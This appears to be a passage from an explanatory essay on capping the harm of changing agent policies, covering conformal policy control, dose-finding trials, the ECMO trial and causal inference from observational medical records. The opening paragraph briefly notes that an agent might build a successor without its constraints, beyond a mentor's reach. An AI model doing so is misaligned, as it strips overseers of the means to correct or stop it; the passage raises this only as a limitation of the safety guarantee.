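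The mentor doesn't have to recognise every dangerous plan, but it must know a safe action whenever it takes over. That may be difficult if the agent's earlier actions created the situation, as when a pilot takes the controls in a steep dive. The agent also treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may be unable to achieve anything that its mentors couldn't.

The guarantee does not cover every harm. A harm that takes a very long description may not trigger a handover, and mentors can cause harm themselves. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop that successor.

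## Limiting harm by limiting how far a policy changes

An agent can also become bolder without trying anything new, by taking some of its usual actions more often. Suppose a software agent repairs faults, and for each fault it chooses between a standard fix and a quick one. Its present policy picks the quick fix at random 2% of the time. Quick fixes cause an outage in 30% of cases and standard fixes in 1%, so the overall outage rate is

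0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 1% ≈ 1.6%

The operator finds this rate acceptable, so the present policy can serve as a safe reference policy. A new policy, which finishes repairs sooner, would pick the quick fix 20% of the time. Its outage rate would be

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 1% = 6.8%

### Estimating the harm of a policy nobody has used

The operator doesn't know the rates of 30% and 1%, but can estimate the 6.8% from the old policy's records. The method is a form of inverse-propensity weighting. Each record's weight is the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's, a number that statisticians call the likelihood ratio. It is 0.2/0.02 = 10 for quick fixes and 0.8/0.98 ≈ 0.82 for standard ones. The weighted outage rate is

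0.02 × 10 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.82 × 1% ≈ 6.8%

A policy that picks the quick fix with probability s has an outage rate of 30% × s + 1% × (1 − s). If the operator's limit is 3%, the agent can pick the quick fix at most 6.9% of the time, about 3.4 times the old share.

A cruder limit doesn't require estimating which fix is dangerous. If no action becomes more than k times as likely as before, total harm can't grow more than k-fold. Letting the outage rate rise from 1.6% to 3% therefore allows a k of about 1.9. This limit is valid but not tight, because a policy that picked the quick fix 1.9 times as often would cause outages only 2.1% of the time.

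The weighted estimate allows more, but it rests on very few events. In 500 records, the operator can expect about ten quick fixes, with three causing outages. Each outage adds 10/500, or two percentage points, to the estimate for the new policy. If only one outage occurred by chance, the estimate would be about 2.8%, and the new policy would seem to meet the limit. The chance of one or none is about 20%.

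### Why choosing a policy spoils its estimate

Suppose the operator picks the largest share of quick fixes, up to 20%, with an estimated outage rate of at most 3%. For simplicity, suppose the 1% outage rate for standard fixes is known.

| Outages from quick fixes in 500 records | Probability | Largest share that looks safe | Real outage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 20% | 20% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 22% | 10.5% | 4.1% |
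| 3 | 22% | 6.9% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 17% | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| 5 or more | 18% | 4.1% or less | 2.2% or less |

On average, the chosen policy has an estimated outage rate of 2.9% and a real one of 3.7%. For any share fixed in advance, the estimate would be right on average. Here it is too low because the operator takes the most risk when the records happen to make quick fixes look safe. Decision theorists call this bias the optimizer's curse.

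Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, named the underlying situation feedback covariate shift. In their example, an engineer measures some proteins, trains a model on the results, and uses it to propose a new protein that should be better. The first data come from one distribution and then determine a new distribution, from which the next input is drawn. In ordinary covariate shift the input distribution also changes, but the change doesn't depend on the earlier data.

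The definition also requires the relation between input and outcome to stay fixed. This is reasonable for proteins, because physical laws determine how well a given protein works. The requirement is not met when deployment itself changes that relation.

Fannjiang and colleagues can put a range around the prediction for the new protein. The range contains the true value with a stated probability, for any model and any sample size. Their method treats each measured protein in turn as if it were the newly designed one, calculates how likely the design program would have been to propose it given the rest of the data, and uses these likelihoods as weights to construct the range.

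They recommend the method for choosing among design programs. But in *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out that the guarantee covers a policy fixed in advance, and that using the ranges to pick a policy reintroduces a dependence that the weights don't correct for.

### How Conformal Policy Control picks a policy

Engineers often keep a new policy close to an old one by penalising the difference between them. But the strength of the penalty does not directly correspond to a level of harm, so someone has to find the right strength by trial and error, which may itself cause harm. Prinster and colleagues start from an acceptable rate of harm and work out how far the policy can change without exceeding it. Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, consider the related case of keeping an existing policy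 except where a limit on risk forces a change.

Conformal Policy Control begins with records from the safe policy. The operator trains a bolder policy on some of them and sets the rest aside as calibration data, used only to estimate harm.

The method then caps the likelihood ratio. For a cap β, each action gets the smaller of its probability under the new policy and β times its probability under the safe policy. The method then rescales the results to add up to one. With a cap of 3, the quick fix gets the smaller of 20% and 6%, and the standard fix keeps its 80%. After rescaling, the quick fix has a probability of 6/86, or 7.0%. This is 3.5 times its probability under the safe policy, slightly above the cap because of the rescaling.

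To choose the cap, the method starts with one so small that it reproduces the safe policy, then raises it in steps. At each step it computes the weighted rate of harm in the calibration data. It stops when the rate exceeds the limit and keeps the last cap that passed. The search goes upward because harm may not rise steadily with the cap. A search that started from the largest cap could stop at one that looked safe by luck, even though smaller caps would have failed.

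The calculation also allows for the unknown outcome of the next observation by adding an imaginary record with the worst possible outcome and the largest weight any action could have. For the repair agent, this amounts to one more outage from a quick fix. If the 500 records contain three outages from quick fixes and five from standard ones, the allowance lowers the permitted share of quick fixes from 6.8% to 5.1%, which corresponds to a cap of about 2.2.

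Applying the allowance to every row of the earlier table reduces the average real outage rate from 3.7% to about 2.9%, just within the limit.

Finally, the agent has to act according to the capped policy, which it can do by rejection sampling. The new policy proposes an action, and a filter either accepts it or rejects it and draws another. With a cap of 2.2, the filter accepts every standard fix but only 2.2 × 2%/20%, or 22%, of quick fixes, so quick fixes make up about 5% of the actions taken. This works even for a language model with too many possible outputs to list, because the filter doesn't have to compute the rescaling. An operator can also change the limit without retraining, although the filter discards some proposals.

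Prinster and colleagues prove that

average harm ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

Here α is the limit and B is the largest possible loss, which is 1 for a yes-or-no harm. The last term, ε, is the relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration record replaces another. If the cap changes by 1% on average, a limit of 3% becomes a guarantee of just under 4%.

When few harms are on record, a single one can change the cap a lot. If one of the three outages from quick fixes had not happened, the chosen cap would be 3.0 instead of 2.2.

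The proof also assumes exact weights. These are simple to compute while all the data come from one safe policy, but after several rounds of changing policies, they require a sum over every order in which the records could have arrived. For 21 records, there are about 5 × 10¹⁹ possible orders. The experiments therefore treat all past data as coming from a single mixture of the past policies, an approximation the guarantee doesn't cover.

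### Tests on medical answers, data selection and sequence design

Prinster and colleagues report three main experiments:

| Task | What counts as harm | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering claims in medical answers | Share of retained claims that are false | 20 targets from 0.5% to 10% | At or below each target |
| Choosing examples to train a model | Picking an example that breaks a constraint | 20% | Within the target on all three data sets |
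| Designing sequences similar to proteins | Proposing an invalid sequence | Several, some above 60% | Kept to the target, against over 80% without the cap |

In the medical test, a language model had already written the answers, and the method only set the minimum confidence required to keep a claim, so the policy did not change. The test is still useful for checking the search from safe to bold, because removing more claims can either raise or lower the share that are false. The method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, and often many more.

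In the second test, the learner started with 48 examples and chose ten more, preferring those it was most uncertain about. The data sets concerned a robot arm, noise from aircraft wings and medical spending. None had real constraints, so the researchers created some by making unusual examples more likely to count as violations. In some cases the capped learner made more accurate predictions than the uncapped one.

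The third test used a small language model that proposed improved sequences over 20 rounds. Moderate limits slightly improved the best sequences found, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on invalid ones. But these limits still allowed more than 60% of proposals to be invalid, which would be unacceptable if each invalid proposal hurt someone.

Another test compared the method with a standard algorithm for searching under unknown constraints. The capped version stayed well below the 40% target, while the standard algorithm exceeded it at all three settings tested.

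In all these tests, the harm was minor and the outcome was known immediately. The tests are good evidence that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but they don't show how often those assumptions hold where harm is serious.

### From the average case to most cases

When a guarantee holds only on average, an unlucky operator can still end up with a dangerous policy. For the repair agent, the average outage rate was 2.9%. In about 20% of cases, the records contained at most one outage from a quick fix, and the chosen policy would cause outages at a rate of 4% or more. An operator has only one set of records and can't tell whether it is one of the misleading ones.

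Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim for a stronger guarantee in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*. In each round, the chance that the chosen policy's real rate of harm exceeds the limit should be at most δ, for example 10%.

Their method estimates the harm of every candidate policy, then estimates how large the worst underestimate among them is likely to be. It does this by repeatedly multiplying each record's contribution to the error by a random number and recording the largest total error across the candidates. It adds a high percentile of these largest errors to every harm estimate as a safety margin. The agent may use any candidate that still meets the limit, and returns to the safe policy if none does. Because the margin covers all the candidates at once, choosing among them no longer introduces a bias.

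That protection can require much more data. Suppose the repair agent's candidates include the policy that picks the quick fix 20% of the time. With 500 records, its estimate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a 90% margin is at least 4.4 points. That exceeds the 3% limit, so every candidate fails. Allowing the agent to pick the quick fix about 5% of the time would take roughly 50,000 records, while Conformal Policy Control allowed that with 500. Before looking at the data, an operator could exclude the candidates that change the policy most to reduce the margin.

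The guarantee is also only asymptotic. The probability of exceeding the limit falls to δ or below as the data grow without end, but the theorem doesn't give a sufficient number of records. It requires a fixed list of candidates, some minimum probability for every action under every policy, and data-collection policies that stabilise over time, so it doesn't cover an agent that keeps changing its behaviour substantially. Since δ applies to each round separately, a δ of 10% permits about two failures in 20 rounds.

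Guo and colleagues compare their method with others on four tasks. In breast cancer diagnosis, the limit on missed cancers was 4%. The system started with 50 records and gained 20 per round. A version of their method that controls harm only on average stayed below the limit from the start, while two existing methods needed more data to meet it. In a stock-picking task, where the harm was choosing the worst of six stocks, the version that limits harm with high probability had the lowest risk and earned about as much as the others. On a set of safety questions that a language model could decline to answer, this version also had the lowest error rate, but it gave fewer correct answers.

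Only the cancer and stock tasks involve feedback covariate shift. The safety question task uses a fixed series of model versions, and the fourth task, filtering medical claims, involves no shift. The comparison with Conformal Policy Control is incomplete because it uses that method's rule for choosing a setting but leaves out its blending of safe and new policies.

The medical task does show the difference between the two guarantees. The filter that Prinster and colleagues used removed fewer claims, but it did not reliably keep the rate of false claims below the limit in individual trials. The high-probability method did, as did Learn Then Test, an older method designed for independent data, but Learn Then Test discarded many more true claims.

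On the safety questions, Learn Then Test stayed below the 10% limit when it started with 512 or 1,024 records from the initial model, but exceeded it in later rounds when it started with 4,096. It doesn't correct for changes in policy, so having more old records made its estimates depend more on a model no longer in use.

Guo and colleagues also replace the sum over all possible orders with a faster approximation, which they checked on cancer data sets small enough for an exact calculation. With the sequence of policies held fixed, the exact estimates of missed cancers were 2.4% for 70 records and 2.3% for 80. The approximate estimates were slightly higher, and so more cautious, at 2.6% and 2.5%.

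### Where the old records run out

Both methods need overlap. If the safe policy never takes an action, β times its probability is zero for every β, so the capped policy never takes it either. This prevents harm from that action but provides no evidence about it. More rounds cannot introduce such an action, but they can gradually make a rare one common, because the reference in each round can be the previous capped policy. An action taken 0.1% of the time would pass 20% after eight rounds if its share doubled every round.

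An agent can instead learn about such actions from a model of its surroundings. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that uses such a model to explore, and falls back on a conservative policy when the model's predictions don't rule out danger. The paper proves that the algorithm stays safe throughout learning. But any model's predictions about actions with no records depend on its assumptions.

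Reweighting also assumes that only the agent's choices change, so the estimates go out of date if a software update makes quick fixes riskier. Prinster and colleagues recommend watching for changes in the mix of cases and recalibrating when they occur.

The operator must also see the losses, because outages missing from the records don't count toward the limit. The limit applies to the average over all cases, so a 3% outage rate could mean 30% for one customer in ten and none for the rest.

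Losses must also have a known maximum. Counting each outage as 1 satisfies this condition but treats a brief interruption like a disaster. If the operator instead allows for a disaster 100 times as bad as an ordinary outage, then with 500 records the worst-case allowance alone adds about 0.2 to the estimated average loss, far above a limit of 0.03. Even if no disaster occurred, the agent would need about 7,000 records before the safe policy itself could pass the test.

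## Clinical trials that adapt as harm appears

A drug that nobody has taken has no old records to reweight. Cancer researchers deal with this in phase I trials, which often test a drug in people for the first time. They start at a low dose and raise it until too many patients have serious side effects.

The harm event is a dose-limiting toxicity, a side effect that the trial's written plan counts as severe enough to limit further treatment. Researchers look for the maximum tolerated dose, the highest one they consider safe enough for later trials. Too much caution is also bad for patients, because many have run out of standard treatments and a very low dose is unlikely to help them.

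### The 3+3 rule

Hather and Mackey (2008), in *Some notable properties of the standard oncology phase I design*, describe the most common procedure:

1. Treat three patients at the lowest dose.
2. If none has a toxicity, treat three new patients at the next dose up.
3. If exactly one does, treat three more at the same dose, and move up only if all three are free of toxicity.
4. If two or more patients at a dose have a toxicity, rule that dose out and go back down.

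The trial ends when at most one of six patients has had a toxicity at some dose and the next dose up is ruled out. The procedure does not specify an acceptable rate of toxicity. Cui (2026), in *The Statistical Compass*, calls it "a rule without a model".

If a dose causes toxicity with probability p, the chance that the trial moves up from it is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵

as Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues (2016) show in *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics*. The first term is a clean run of three. The second is one toxicity in the first three patients and none in the next three. These are the possible results when the true rate is 30%:

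| Toxicities in the first three | Toxicities in the next three | Probability | Decision | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 34.3% | Move up | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 15.1% | Move up | 17% |
| 1 | 1 or more | 29.0% | Rule out | 33% to 67% |
| 2 or 3 | – | 21.6% | Rule out | 67% or 100% |

The dose passes 49% of the time. Its observed toxicity rate averages about 5% when it passes and 53% when it fails. Three patients without toxicity are very weak evidence of safety, because at the 95% confidence level they rule out only toxicity rates above 63%.

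A dose that passes on three patients is given to three more before the trial can select it. Hather and Mackey work out the worst case, in which doses below some level are harmless and all doses from that level up have the same unacceptable rate of toxicity. The chance of selecting a dose with at least 25% toxicity is then 57%, and their formula gives 45% for a threshold of 30%.

A trial reaches higher doses faster if it treats one patient at a time until the first toxicity, but this raises the 57% to 74%. Groups of four are safer, but they have at least a 30% chance of selecting a dose with a toxicity rate below 15%, even when patients could have tolerated more.

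The selected dose always has an observed toxicity rate of 0% or 17% (none or one of six patients), whatever its true rate, because the rule rejects any dose with a higher observed rate. A second sample corrects this, and Hather and Mackey note that researchers commonly treat another 12 to 18 patients at the selected dose. If the true rate is 30%, the chance of seeing at most one toxicity in 15 new patients is under 4%. The new results give an unbiased estimate as long as researchers don't pool them with those from the original six patients.

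### Using a model to choose the next dose

The 3+3 rule uses only the results from the current dose. In *Continual reassessment method*, O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher (1990) proposed using every patient's result to estimate toxicity at every dose. The method, known as CRM, starts with a model of how toxicity rises with dose and updates it by Bayes' rule. The next patients then receive the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to a chosen target.

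Suppose the target is 30% and there are just three theories, each with a prior of one third:

| Theory | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Medium | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Harsh | 30% | 50% | 70% |

Three patients take dose 1 without a toxicity. The posteriors become 44%, 38% and 18%, and the estimated toxicity is 25% for dose 2 and 45% for dose 3. The trial moves to dose 2. No patient has taken that dose yet, so its estimate comes entirely from the assumed link between doses.

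Now suppose two of the three patients on dose 2 have a toxicity. Under the 3+3 rule, the trial would abandon the dose. The CRM estimates the toxicity rate at 37% for dose 2 and 18% for dose 1, so the trial stays at dose 2, whose rate is closer to the target.

That may seem reckless. Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998) argued in *Cancer phase I clinical trials* for controlling the probability of an overdose directly. Their method, escalation with overdose control, picks the highest dose whose posterior probability of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose is at most α. After those two toxicities, the harsh theory has a posterior probability of 44%, and so does dose 2 being above the target. That is more than an α of 25% allows, so the trial goes back to dose 1.

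As with Bayesian guardrails, trial designers must choose between acting on an average over the theories and allowing for a bad one. If the real toxicity curve is steeper than any of the theories allows, the true chance of an overdose can be well above α.

### How often the designs find the right dose

*Changing the Paradigm for the Treatment and Development of New Therapies*, which is about a kidney disease, compares the two approaches in 10,000 simulated trials with a target of 30%. In one scenario, the designs selected each dose this often:

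| True toxicity of the dose | Selected by 3+3 | Selected by CRM |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.3% | 10.9% |
| 30% (correct) | 34.6% | 62.2% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 24.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 2.8% |

The CRM finds the correct dose far more often than the older 3+3 rule, but it also selects a dose that is too toxic in 27% of trials, compared with 15% for the 3+3 rule. The 3+3 rule appears safer mostly because it stops at doses that are too low, and in half of these trials it recommends a harmless dose that may also be ineffective.

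Caution has a similar drawback in model-based designs. In *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials*, one Bayesian design often missed the correct dose, especially when the correct dose was the lowest. The paper suggests that a strict rule against overdosing made those trials stop early.

No design is reliable with so few patients. *Dose-finding design based on level set estimation* (2025) reports ten scenarios in which the CRM picked the correct dose between 42% and 87% of the time. BOIN, a popular simpler method that compares the observed toxicity at the current dose with fixed cut-offs, picked it 39% to 74% of the time. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found that every design they tested did much better when toxicity differed clearly between neighbouring doses, which researchers can't know in advance.

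Averages also hide how much results vary between individual trials. Oron and Hoff (2012), in *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, showed that model-based designs tend to settle early on one dose, and that the chance order in which patients arrive can determine which dose. A trial may stay at one dose only because each new patient barely changes the estimate, so staying there doesn't show that the trial has found the right dose.

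In *Up-and-Down*, Oron and Flournoy (2024) prefer a family of designs from the 1940s, when researchers used it to test explosives and human senses. In one version with a 30% toxicity target, the trial lowers the dose after any toxicity. If a patient has no toxicity, the trial raises the dose with probability 0.3/0.7, or 43%, and otherwise repeats it. At a dose with exactly 30% toxicity, the chance of moving up is 0.7 × 43% = 30%, the same as the chance of moving down. The dose therefore keeps moving around the target, and the trial can recover from an unlucky start.

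They simulated trials with 30 patients and eight doses on 500 toxicity curves. A related up-and-down design was among the best at picking a dose with 20% to 40% toxicity. The model-based designs treated more patients at such doses on average, but the number varied about twice as much between trials. For one version of the CRM, in the hardest setting, the most common number of patients treated at such doses was zero. Oron and Flournoy, who advocate up-and-down designs, concede one valid objection, which is that the random walk returns more readily to doses that have already hurt several patients.

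### Toxicity estimates that are wrong in both directions

An agent that stops taking an action after it causes harm tends to overestimate how harmful that action is. Dose-finding trials tend to overestimate harm at high doses for this reason, but to underestimate it at low doses, because they also leave a dose when it goes well. If three patients at a low dose happen to have no harm, the trial moves to a higher dose, and the recorded harm rate at the low dose may remain zero.

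Flournoy and Oron worked out this bias in *Adjusting for Bias Induced by Informative Dose Selection Procedures* (2018) and in a journal paper two years later. Their formula is the same covariance formula that Shin and colleagues give for bandits. On average, the observed toxicity rates are almost unbiased near the target, too low below it, and too high above it, so toxicity seems to rise more steeply with dose than it really does. The effect is usually stronger for the CRM than for up-and-down designs, because the CRM's dose choices depend more heavily on earlier results.

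The correction they suggest is to add one imaginary patient to each dose, who counts as having a toxicity to the extent of the target Γ:

corrected rate = (toxicities + Γ) / (patients + 1)

With a target of 30%, zero toxicities in three patients becomes 0.3/4 = 7.5%, and three in three becomes 3.3/4 = 82.5%. For the first visit to a dose under the 3+3 rule, the averages are:

| True toxicity | Average observed rate | Average corrected rate |
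|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2% | 12.7% |
| 30% | 29.3% | 29.5% |
| 50% | 53.1% | 47.8% |

With three to six patients per dose, the correction is too large and makes the dangerous dose look safer than it is. Oron and Flournoy call it an ad hoc fix and recommend it mainly because it reduces the exaggeration in the fitted curve's slope. They also advise against using these data to estimate toxicity far from the target. Many rules for excluding dangerous doses depend on such estimates and so, in their view, exclude doses too readily.

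The correction does little about the more dangerous error, which is underestimating the toxicity of a dose that passes. Among trials in which the dose with 30% toxicity passes, it raises the average estimate from 5% to 11%. The bias in the table is calculated over all trials, both passed and failed, and the average estimate across those was already close to 30% before the correction.

### One control infant

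Trials that compare treatments can adapt too, by assigning more patients to whichever treatment is doing better. The best-known example tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine takes over the work of the lungs, on newborns with severe respiratory failure. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, expected at least 80% of eligible infants to die on conventional treatment and were reluctant to withhold ECMO from half of the infants.

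A trial of ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation) in infants used a "randomized play-the-winner" rule. An urn starts with one ball for each treatment, and a random draw, with replacement, decides the next infant's treatment. Each survival on ECMO or death on conventional treatment adds an ECMO ball, and each death on ECMO or survival on conventional treatment adds a conventional ball. Random assignment stops once the urn has gained ten balls of one kind.

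The first infant got ECMO and survived, which made the odds 2 to 1 that the next would be assigned to ECMO. The second got conventional treatment and died, which raised the odds to 3 to 1. The next eight were all randomly assigned to ECMO and survived, and the stopping rule took effect. Two more infants then got ECMO without random assignment and also survived. In total, all eleven infants on ECMO survived, and the one on conventional treatment died.

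Bartlett and colleagues wrote that the study "proves" that ECMO improves survival. But at the 95% level, one death in one patient is compatible with any death rate above 5%, and eleven survivals are compatible with any rate up to 24%, so the ranges overlap between 5% and 24%. The one control infant was also the oldest of the twelve at entry and tied for the lightest, and such differences cannot average out in a group of one.

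The case for ECMO therefore rested mostly on the belief that nearly all these infants would otherwise have died. The researchers had grounds for this, including high death rates at their own hospital before ECMO. They also reported on ten later infants. Eight received ECMO and lived, and the two who went without it died. But nobody assigned those ten to treatment at random, and records from earlier years can't show how the same infants would have fared under current care.

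The lopsided result was a likely product of the design. If ECMO saved every infant and conventional treatment saved none, the design had a 36% chance of assigning at most one of the first ten infants to conventional treatment. Starting with three balls of each kind would have cut this to 13%, and Bartlett and colleagues say in retrospect that they should have started with two or three pairs.

Doctors continued to disagree about ECMO, and *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) gives "varying interpretation of the available evidence" as its reason for testing it again. The trial randomly assigned infants across the UK to referral for ECMO or to conventional care, kept the odds of assignment fixed as results came in, and found that ECMO saved lives. The 1985 rule had protected the infants in its own trial, but it left so much doubt that other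 infants were still being assigned to the worse treatment a decade later.

### The argument over shifting the odds

Play-the-winner is one form of response-adaptive randomisation, which changes the probability of assigning each treatment as results arrive. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, trace the theory to the 1930s. They describe a literature whose conclusions are hard to reconcile, and real effects support each side of the debate.

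The case for adapting a trial is that it can reduce deaths among its patients. Suppose one treatment has a death rate of 40% and the other 20%. With 100 patients on each, 60 die. If the trial instead correctly identifies the better treatment halfway through and gives it to 90% of the remaining patients, 52 die, eight fewer.

The variance of the estimated difference is then 29% higher, because only 60 patients got the worse treatment. Matching the original precision would take about 257 patients, so everyone outside the trial would wait longer for an answer. The trial may also favor the worse treatment. If the death rates are 25% and 20%, the worse treatment will look better at the halfway point about a quarter of the time.

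Drift in the patient population is a more serious threat, because it can create a difference where none exists. Suppose the two treatments are equally good, but later patients are healthier, so that the death rate falls from 40% in the first half to 20% in the second. By luck, treatment A is slightly ahead at the halfway point and gets 90 of the last 100 patients. Leaving that small early lead out of the count, the expected totals are:

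| | First half | Second half | Overall death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 20 deaths in 50 | 18 deaths in 90 | 27% |
| Treatment B | 20 deaths in 50 | 2 deaths in 10 | 37% |

Treatment A looks ten points better only because more of its patients came late. Keeping the odds at 50:50 throughout would prevent this. So would comparing the treatments within each half and then combining the results, provided the odds stay fixed within each half. But the comparison in the second half has only ten patients on one side, so the adaptive trial loses some precision in exchange for the lives it saved.

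A software agent that moves traffic toward the version of a service that has had fewer outages faces the same problem whenever the traffic itself changes. It is probably worse off than a hospital, because its surroundings can change within hours and it may never have had a period when it split traffic 50:50.

### What regulators ask for, and what trials record

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) brings together drug regulators and companies to write common guidelines. In June 2025, it endorsed a draft guideline, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (E20), for public consultation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the text that September as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials*, marked as non-binding and not for implementation.

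The ICH E20 draft guideline covers confirmatory trials, the late-stage trials that test whether a treatment works, and is not aimed at first-in-human dose-finding. According to pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials*, researchers should limit the chance of a false positive, estimate treatment effects appropriately and protect the integrity of the trial. A statistically significant result is therefore not enough if adaptation has inflated the estimated benefit. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (2021) reviews ways to remove or reduce that bias. It does not cover operational bias, which can arise when people who have seen early results start treating or choosing patients differently. To prevent this, in many trials only an independent monitoring board sees results by treatment while the trial is running. The board can recommend stopping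 the trial if one group is being harmed.

Few agents that act on their own have such a board, and often their propensities, the probabilities of choosing each action, aren't known either. In the 1985 trial, statisticians prepared the assignments in sealed envelopes without knowing which code meant ECMO, and the urn fixed the probability of every draw. The control infant had a one in three chance of getting conventional treatment, so his death gets a weight of 3. Over ten random assignments, the weighted death rate on conventional treatment is 3/10, or 30%, although the only infant who got it died. Known propensities make an unbiased estimate possible, but they can't make up for a missing control group. The 3+3 rule doesn't allow this weighting because it never chooses the dose at random.

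Researchers also decide before a trial what counts as harm, and the treatment being tested can't influence that definition. Hather and Mackey explain that researchers count a listed side effect as a toxicity if they can't rule out the drug as its cause. No comparable rule applies to an agent that restarts a crashed service before the monitoring software detects the crash.

Even these records have gaps. Phase I trials have traditionally counted toxicities only in the first cycle of treatment, so slower harms don't affect the choice of dose. Sometimes doctors recognise a side effect as a toxicity only after several patients have had it, by which time others may already be on a higher dose. The eleven infants counted as ECMO survivors had lived to leave hospital, but three of them later died, one from a brain haemorrhage that began during the treatment.

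## Observational records from medicine, courts and policing

Most records of harm come from people doing their ordinary jobs. Doctors treat the patients who look sickest, judges release the defendants who look safest, and police patrol where they expect crime. They don't write down the probability of each choice, known as its propensity, so an analyst has to estimate it afterwards from whatever the records contain.

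### When treatment changes the warning signs

Suppose a hospital gives an early treatment to a random half of its patients. The treatment cuts the chance of a warning sign, such as a high fever, from 60% to 20%. Doctors then give a later treatment to 90% of the patients with the sign and 10% of those without it. These are the shares of patients who come to harm:

| | No later treatment | Later treatment |
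|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 60% | 40% |
| No warning sign | 10% | 5% |

The later treatment helps both groups. But across all the records, 35% of the patients who got it came to harm, compared with 13% of those who didn't, because doctors gave it mostly to patients with the sign.

The sign is a confounder here, so the analyst should compare patients who are alike in that respect. Overall, 40% of patients have the sign. The harm rates if everyone or no one got the later treatment are therefore

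everyone: 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 5% = 19%

no one: 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%

The same adjustment gives the wrong answer about the early treatment, which prevents harm by preventing the sign. Adjusting for the sign removes that benefit from the estimate. Among patients with the sign who got the later treatment, 40% come to harm whether or not they had the early one. In every other cell of the table, the rate of harm is also the same with or without the early treatment, so an analyst who adjusts for the sign will conclude that the early treatment does nothing.

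The analyst therefore has to adjust for the sign when judging the later treatment, but not when judging the early one. James Robins published a general solution in 1986, now known as the g-formula, which follows the order of events. For a plan that fixes both treatments, it adds up the following product over the possible values of the sign:

P(sign | early treatment) × P(harm | early treatment, sign, later treatment)

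If everyone gets the later treatment, the harm rate is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 5% = 26% without the early treatment and 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12% with it. The formula gives these results for all four plans:

| | No later treatment | Later treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No early treatment | 40% | 26% |
| Early treatment | 20% | 12% |

With more than two treatments, the formula adds another pair of factors for each step. It requires overlap at every step. If doctors gave the later treatment to every patient with the sign, nobody would know the 60% figure, and analysts would have to use worst-case bounds instead. The records must also contain every confounder.

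### Zidovudine and survival

*Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine* (Hernán, Brumback and Robins, 2000) deals with this kind of feedback in records on zidovudine, an early HIV drug. Doctors tended to start the drug when a patient's CD4 count, a measure of the immune cells that HIV destroys, was low. A low count also predicts death, and the drug affects later counts, so the CD4 count has the same role as the warning sign.

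The data came from a study that asked gay and bisexual men in four US metropolitan areas to come in every six months. The analysis covered 2,178 men with HIV who had no AIDS-defining illness and weren't on antiretroviral drugs when their follow-up began. Half of them were followed for at least 69 months. In that time 1,296 men started zidovudine and 750 died. The estimates below are the death rate on the drug divided by the death rate off it:

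| Analysis | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.6 | 3.0 to 4.3 |
| Adjusted for health at the start | 2.3 | 1.9 to 2.8 |
| Also weighted for later health | 0.7 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Ordinary adjustment for later health | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

The drug seems to more than double the death rate without the weights, but seems to cut it by about a quarter with them.

The weighting is a form of inverse-propensity weighting. For each month of each man's record, Hernán and colleagues estimated the probability that a man with his medical history would receive the treatment he did, and gave more weight to the less likely treatment histories. In the hospital example, weighting gives the same 19% and 30% as the g-formula. The two methods can differ when there are too many possible histories to estimate each separately. The researchers preferred weighting partly because a g-formula built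 from many small models makes it hard to tell whether the data are consistent with no effect.

The ratio of 0.4, which makes the drug look even better, comes from mistakenly adjusting for something the drug changes. This mistake can hide a benefit, as in the hospital example, or make one appear where none exists. Suppose a quarter of men have weak bone marrow, which always gives them a low red blood cell count and a 40% risk of death. The other men have a 10% risk. The drug doesn't affect survival, but it lowers the red cell count of half the men with healthy marrow.

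Among men with low counts, all those off the drug have weak marrow, and 40% of them die. Only two in five of those on the drug have weak marrow, so 22% die. The drug seems to prevent almost half of the deaths in this group because it also gives healthy men low counts. Hernán and colleagues make this point using red cell counts and bone marrow.

The estimate of 0.7 is less certain than the change of direction might suggest. Two years into follow-up, some men's treatment histories had an estimated probability of only 0.002, which corresponds to a weight of 500. The researchers reduced these extreme weights by multiplying each weight by the probability of the same history given only the man's health at the start. This gave an interval of 0.57 to 0.96. Without this adjustment, the interval was 0.54 to 1.05, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

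Both intervals also assume that the records include every confounder. The researchers say this assumption can't be tested from the data and is never exactly true. The real benefit would be larger than the estimate if doctors gave the drug sooner to men who looked ill in ways nobody recorded, and smaller if men who took better care of themselves were more likely to ask for it.

### Asthma as a sign of safety

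These problems matter even when a hospital only wants to predict who will die. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an example from the 1990s, a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home.

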